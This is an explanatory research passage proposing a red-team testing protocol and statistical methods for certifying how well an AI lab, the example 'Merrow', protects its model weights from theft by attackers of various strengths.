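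## How could red-team tests certify a level of protection for model weights?

A certificate would state how likely a given kind of attacker is to steal a lab's model weights, and how long that estimate holds. No published standard explains how to produce one from red-team results. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society which security projects would be most cost-effective, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second. The specifications would set out who is on the team, what resources it has, which attacks it may use and who is accountable. No such specifications exist yet for tests that imitate OC5 attackers.

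*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that red-teaming collects evidence but doesn't prove that a lab's protections are sufficient. It gave one developer a score of 10% for such proof, and recommends that developers argue in advance that their protections will be enough. A protocol can partly answer this objection by setting the claimed level of protection before the first attack, so that the results can contradict it.

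The protocol below is for Merrow, and combines published proposals with some new steps.

| Step | What happens | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Write the claim | State the attacker, asset, period, limit on p and confidence | RAND's grades of attacker; the numerical limit is new |
| Qualify the teams | Each team first attacks reference targets | Kaur, for tests of AI models; using it for networks is new |
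| List the routes | Mark each route as tested, judged by experts or excluded | RAND's 38 attack vectors; the marking is new |
| Fix the rules | Decide beforehand what counts as a success and when to stop | Kaur, and Lardieri and colleagues |
| Draw lots | Choose dates at random, and which campaigns to announce | New |
| Use many teams | Teams share no notes, tools or access | Kaur, for tests of AI models |
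| Set an expiry date | Name the events that require a retest | New |

### Writing the claim

Merrow might claim with 95% confidence that an OC3 group starting from the internet has at most a 10% chance of stealing the weights in a four-week campaign, by the routes tested. The claim would apply for six months. The confidence level means that if the true chance of theft were above 10%, Merrow would have less than a 5% chance of getting the certificate. Even a 10% chance isn't very reassuring, because three such campaigns would have a 27% chance of at least one theft.

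The claim also has to specify which copies of the weights it covers. RAND considers five settings in which a lab must protect them: training, research, the lab's own use, service to the public, and use on customers' premises. A decoy in Merrow's main data centre tests only the protection there. The claim should probably also exclude attacks by Merrow's own government. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state against domestic organizations.

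### Testing the testers

RAND's list for SL3 calls for an elite outside team whose members have a record of finding and exploiting flaws and would often have worked in groups such as Google's Project Zero. Firms can also be accredited under a standard that CREST introduced in August 2026 for companies that test AI applications (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). But neither a record nor an accreditation shows how often a team would get into a weakly protected lab. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is about tampering with AI models, adds that conventional red teams usually know little about attacks on machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may lack the skills of state hackers.

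Kaur recommends a positive control for tests of AI models. Testers first try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and measure how often they can bring it out. A positive control for network tests could use copies of networks that criminals have broken into, with their original flaws intact. Nevo proposes government testbeds for intrusion attempts on AI hardware, which could host some of these copies.

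Suppose the teams get into such networks in 12 of 20 campaigns, then fail in all 29 campaigns against Merrow. The upper limit on the teams' success probability at Merrow is 10%. If they succeed 60% as often as real OC3 groups would, the limit for those groups is 16%. It could be as high as 25%, because a team with a true success rate of 39% might also get in 12 times out of 20. If the teams had got in all 20 times, that 25% would fall to about 11%. These figures assume that the teams fall short of real groups by the same proportion at Merrow as on the reference networks, which may not be true. Testers may also search a network for longer if they know it has a way in.

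The certifier should therefore mix in some well-protected networks. Testing these also shows whether the teams' results distinguish strong networks from weak ones, which matters more than how often the teams succeed. If a team gets into 90% of weak networks and 10% of strong ones, each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the target is strong by 9. If it gets into 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns in a row multiply those odds by only 7.6.

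### How many campaigns?

By the zero-success formula given earlier, 29 independent campaigns with no successful attack are enough to show with 95% confidence that p is 10% or less. Kaur warns against counting each attempt within a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who tries a hundred things, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run one trial. Kaur considers counting these attempts separately the easiest way for evaluators to misuse the statistics in their own favour.

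Repeated campaigns by the same team also provide less evidence than independent ones, according to the formula for correlated campaigns given earlier. If any two campaigns by one team have a correlation of 0.2, fourteen teams that run three campaigns each (42 in total) provide as much evidence as 30 independent campaigns. Ten teams would have to run six each (60 in total) for the same result.

A lab that meets the claim can still fail this test. A lab with p = 1% would get through 29 campaigns without losing the decoy 75% of the time, but a lab with p = 5% would do so only 23% of the time. Merrow could choose a more forgiving plan, with 46 independent campaigns and one loss of the decoy allowed, but it has to choose beforehand. If it planned 29 campaigns, lost the decoy once and then extended the test to 46, a lab with p = 10% would have a 7% chance of getting a certificate instead of 5%.

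The rules should also cover campaigns that end early. If Merrow's trusted agents stop a team to protect a live server, the campaign could count as a success for the attackers unless the team fails to complete the attack on an isolated copy. Otherwise Merrow could protect its record by stopping any team that got close. Merrow should also disclose every test series it begins, including those it fails.

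A sequential test can stop sooner because it checks the evidence after every campaign. Abraham Wald developed the best-known version, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War, as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* (2010) recounts. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Statistical Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the rule for outcomes with two possible values. Suppose the certifier wants to choose between p = 40% and p = 10%, with a 5% chance of error each way:

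1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 1.5 whenever the defence holds, because that outcome is 0.9/0.6 times as probable if p is 10%.
3. Divide it by 4 whenever the attack succeeds, because that outcome is 0.4/0.1 times as probable if p is 40%.
4. Choose p = 10% if the score reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), and p = 40% if it falls to 1/19.

Eight defences in a row bring the score to 25.6, and the test stops. If one attack succeeds along the way, the test needs 11 defences instead of 8. If p is 10%, the test takes about 13 campaigns on average. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) notes that Wald's test minimizes the average number of observations needed to decide between two such hypotheses.

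However, the result supports only the choice between those two values. Eight defences in a row are compatible with a p of up to 31%, at 95% confidence, and a lab with p = 23% would have a roughly even chance of being declared a 10% lab. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* criticizes Wald's test for being efficient only at some values of p and for having no upper limit on its length, and proposes stopping rules based on confidence limits instead. Such a rule would need at least 29 campaigns to certify Merrow, because even with no losses it takes that many to bring the upper confidence limit on p down to 10%. It could still reject weak labs quickly. A lab with p = 40% would take 2.5 campaigns on average to lose the decoy for the first time.

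The 5% error rates are a convention. Lardieri and colleagues describe 5% as generally accepted for one kind of error and 5–20% for the other. Kaur instead bases the standard on how bad each error would be. If wrongly trusting a lab is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses seemed equally likely before the test, the results have to be 100 times as likely under the safer hypothesis as under the other. In Merrow's sequential test, that would take 12 defences in a row instead of 8.

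### Dates and expiry

The certifier would choose the start dates at random and keep them secret from the defenders and from the managers who could order temporary upgrades. It could announce a few extra campaigns, also chosen at random, to measure the effect of advance notice, but only unannounced campaigns would count towards the certificate.

If six teams attacked at a time, 42 four-week campaigns would take 28 weeks. Six is probably near the limit, because one noisy team could expose the others or distract the defenders from them. Even on that schedule, AI's cyber capabilities would double more than once between the first campaign and the last, at AISI's faster estimate.

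A six-month certificate would therefore be fairly old by the time it expired. It should lapse earlier if Merrow redesigns a tested system, moves the weights to a new setting, or suffers a real intrusion. It should also lapse if a new AI model extracts the decoy from the isolated copy described earlier.

### Testing barriers separately

Merrow can get more out of the same number of attacks by testing its barriers one at a time. Suppose a thief has to get into the network, then reach the storage servers, and finally copy the file out. The chance that a campaign succeeds is

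p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where p₂ is the chance of reaching the storage servers *for an attacker who has already got into the network*, and p₃ is the chance of copying the file for one who has already reached those servers. Assumed-breach tests can measure p₂ and p₃ by starting teams at the right place.

Suppose each of the three barriers holds in ten tests out of ten. To be 95% confident that all three limits are correct, we need about 98.3% confidence in each, which gives a limit of 0.336 per barrier. The limit on p is then 0.336³, or about 4%. Thirty complete campaigns without a success would give a limit of only 9.5%, and it would take 78 to match the limit from the barrier tests. The separate tests may also be shorter, since no team has to get through the whole network.

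Testing each barrier separately works only if the teams start from realistic conditions. An attacker who has beaten the first barrier may have picked up passwords on the way, or may have set off an alarm. Attackers who get that far are also more skilled on average. Suppose half of OC3 groups have a 40% chance of beating each barrier and the other half have a 2% chance. Teams drawn at random would beat each barrier 21% of the time, which suggests that p, the chance of beating all three, is 0.21³, or 0.9%. The true average is 3.2%, because almost every group that reaches the second barrier is from the stronger half. The certifier can reduce this error by using the best teams for the later barriers.

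One shared weakness can invalidate the multiplication. If a single administrator's account controls all three barriers, an attacker who gets through the first by stealing that account also gets through the other two. Both p₂ and p₃ are then 1, and p equals p₁, for which ten tests give a limit of 26%. The assumed-breach tests might not reveal this, because nobody beat the first barrier and so nobody knows what credentials a successful attacker would have. Even if there were only a 5% chance that an attacker had such an account, p could be as high as 9%.

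The more barriers there are, the more the result depends on their independence. RAND wants eight independent layers for SL5. If each layer held in all six of its tests, the same calculation would limit p to 1.1%, even though attackers might get through any single layer up to 57% of the time. Forty-eight short tests can't justify that much confidence, most of which comes from assuming that the layers share no weakness. The certifier should look for common accounts, software, suppliers and staff before multiplying the layers' probabilities.

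### What can stand in for a state's time and money?

Giving a red team inside information and access can replace some of the work that a richer attacker would do. RAND's elite team may ask for any access or information that would help it test another part of the system. It is hard to estimate how much attacker effort each kind of help replaces.

Merrow could measure this on a small scale by giving the source code to half of its teams, chosen at random. If teams with the code beat a barrier in five weeks on average and the others need 15, the code saves teams like these about ten weeks at that barrier. That wouldn't show that the code makes them equivalent to an OC5 attacker. Thiergart and colleagues imagine an operation on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years. Over two years, that is about 96,000 person-weeks of work, or 2,400 times the 40 that ten testers do in four weeks. No experiment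 has shown that any amount of help makes up such a difference. The code also doesn't help testers do some things a state can do, such as recruit an employee of the company that makes Merrow's servers.

Budget is also an unreliable way to compare a red team with a real attacker. RAND notes that analysts often measure security by the price of an attack, such as $500,000 for a way to run code in the Chrome browser. A state that already has such a tool can use it again for much less. A red team with the same budget as one state operation would therefore be much weaker than that operation.

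Giving the testers the access a state would gain is safer than guessing how much the state's resources would help it. Merrow could give a team full control of everything outside the last barrier and test only that barrier. Nobody would then need to estimate how many zero-days a state would need to get that far. But a state could also be better at beating the last barrier, so the result still applies only to attackers no more skilled than the team. The exceptions are barriers that don't depend on the attacker's skill, such as the hardware limits on outgoing data described earlier. An engineer's measurement of such a limit may be better evidence than a red-team test.

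### When expert judgement decides the result

Some routes can't be tested, such as bribing several employees or going through a supplier, so experts have to estimate the risk from them. Suppose tests put an upper bound of 4% on p for the tested routes, and three experts estimate the chance that an OC3 group would succeed by one of the untested routes.

| Expert's estimate for the untested routes | Total, with the tested routes at 4% | Total, if the tested routes were perfectly safe |
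|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 15% | 18% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 30% |

Choosing a different expert changes the total by up to 24 percentage points, while making every tested route perfect changes it by no more than four points, so further tests of the same routes would waste money. The certificate should give the range of the three estimates, because an average would hide the disagreement. The problem is worse for stronger attackers, since RAND's experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do than about OC1 to OC3.

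There is also no good way to tell which expert is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so neither experts nor the issuer of a certificate can compare estimates with real outcomes.

Tests can replace part of the certifier's judgement if the certifier splits a route into steps, as in the earlier example of the bribed employee. If 29 independent campaigns that start with an employee's access all fail, the limit for this route is 10%, even if every employee would accept a bribe. This assumes that the testers know as much as a real employee and that the group recruits only one person.

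Other routes have no obvious test. *AI Integrity* proposes government-led exercises in which teams try to tamper with frontier models, but expresses uncertainty about how to test the poisoning of training data. Poisoning isn't a way to steal weights, but it is similarly unclear how to test for theft by suppliers with hidden loyalties.

### Objections

Cost is the most obvious objection. At the prices DOT&E has reported for its assessments, 42 campaigns would cost about $17 million to $34 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a leading lab could afford the campaigns at least once. A small lab probably couldn't, and even a large one may find it excessive to pay for them again every six months. Testing barriers separately would reduce the cost. Merrow could also begin with a sequential test and pay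 for the full series only if that goes well.

A more serious drawback is the number of people who would learn how Merrow protects its weights. Lardieri and colleagues found that teams of 9 to 14 testers worked best, so 14 teams would have between 126 and 196 members. RAND's SL3 list allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights, and some of RAND's experts think that access of any kind must be limited to the low tens of people. Testers wouldn't need access to the real weights, but they would know where the weak points are. Merrow could give the design and code to only a few teams. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough for SL5, and the same doubt would apply to outside testers.

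Publishing the number of campaigns and successes creates much less risk, as long as the certifier gives the details of each attack only to the lab.

Tests can also damage live systems, especially near the weights. Teams can use a decoy file to avoid exposing the real weights, and they can try destructive attacks on a copy of the storage system. Nevo wants the US government to fund small, highly secure data centres as prototypes, and teams could test these before anybody relies on them. But tests on a copy can't replace unannounced campaigns on the real network.

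A lab usually wants the testers it hires to find flaws, but a lab that needs a certificate wants them to fail. If Merrow chose and paid the teams, the teams would have a reason to hold back. The certifier should choose them, pay them from a fund that Merrow can't control, and offer a bonus for each success. It could also run a few extra campaigns that don't count towards the result, with a weakness planted on the way to the decoy. A team that kept missing planted weaknesses would lose its qualification.

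*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise argues that outside testing should be mandatory. But outsiders have their own interests. Several of Gekker's co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI labs, and they disclose that the standards they recommend could bring the company more business. RAND had independent reviewers check whether this conflict of interest had influenced the recommendations.

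The hardest objection to answer is that no private team can act as an OC5 attacker. *AI Integrity* and Nevo both propose government-led exercises, which would be much more realistic. But at Nevo's proposed rate of four a year, a lab would need more than seven years to complete 29 exercises. The tested system would also keep changing, because Nevo wants labs to repair critical flaws quickly. And a US agency can't be sure it knows the methods of a foreign one. A few government exercises in which the defence held would be encouraging, but they wouldn't support a low limit on p.

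### What each level's certificate could claim

| Level | What tests could certify | What would rest on other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A limit of about 5% against amateurs, from dozens of cheap campaigns, many of them by AI agents | Very little |
| SL2 | A similar limit against professionals who attack over the network or by phishing | Attacks through suppliers |
| SL3 | A limit of about 10% against outside criminals, and a separate limit for one employee acting alone | Extortion, suppliers and groups of employees |
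| SL4 | Limits for single barriers, against teams that start with generous access | The overall chance of stopping an intelligence agency |
| SL5 | Physical limits, such as how fast data can leave | Nearly everything else |

Tests are much better at refuting a claim that a lab meets SL4 or SL5 as a whole than at supporting one. If OC3 teams without special help copied out the decoy in all three of three campaigns, nobody should believe that the lab stops most attacks by states. Even for an OC3 group, the chance of three successes in a row would be only 0.8% if p were 20%.

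A public certificate should therefore avoid a bare statement such as "SL3 certified", and give the numbers behind it. That would be unusual. Kaur looked at nine public documents on frontier AI models and found only one case where a developer gave both the exact number of harmful results and the exact number of trials. Merrow's certificate might read:

> From March to September 2027, 14 outside teams each ran three unannounced four-week campaigns against Merrow's main data centre. They started from the internet and used AI models available to the public in March. Before the test, they had broken into all 20 reference networks, which criminals had once breached. No team extracted the decoy. Allowing for repeated campaigns by the same teams, the chance that another such campaign would succeed is at most 10%, with 95% confidence. No team tried bribery, threats, physical entry or attacks on suppliers.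 Three experts put the chance that a criminal group would succeed by one of these routes at 5%, 15% and 30%. Merrow began one earlier test series, in February 2027, and lost the decoy in the second campaign. This certificate does not cover attacks by states. It expires on 31 March 2028, or sooner if Merrow moves the weights, redesigns a tested system or suffers an intrusion, or if a new AI model extracts the decoy from the test copy.
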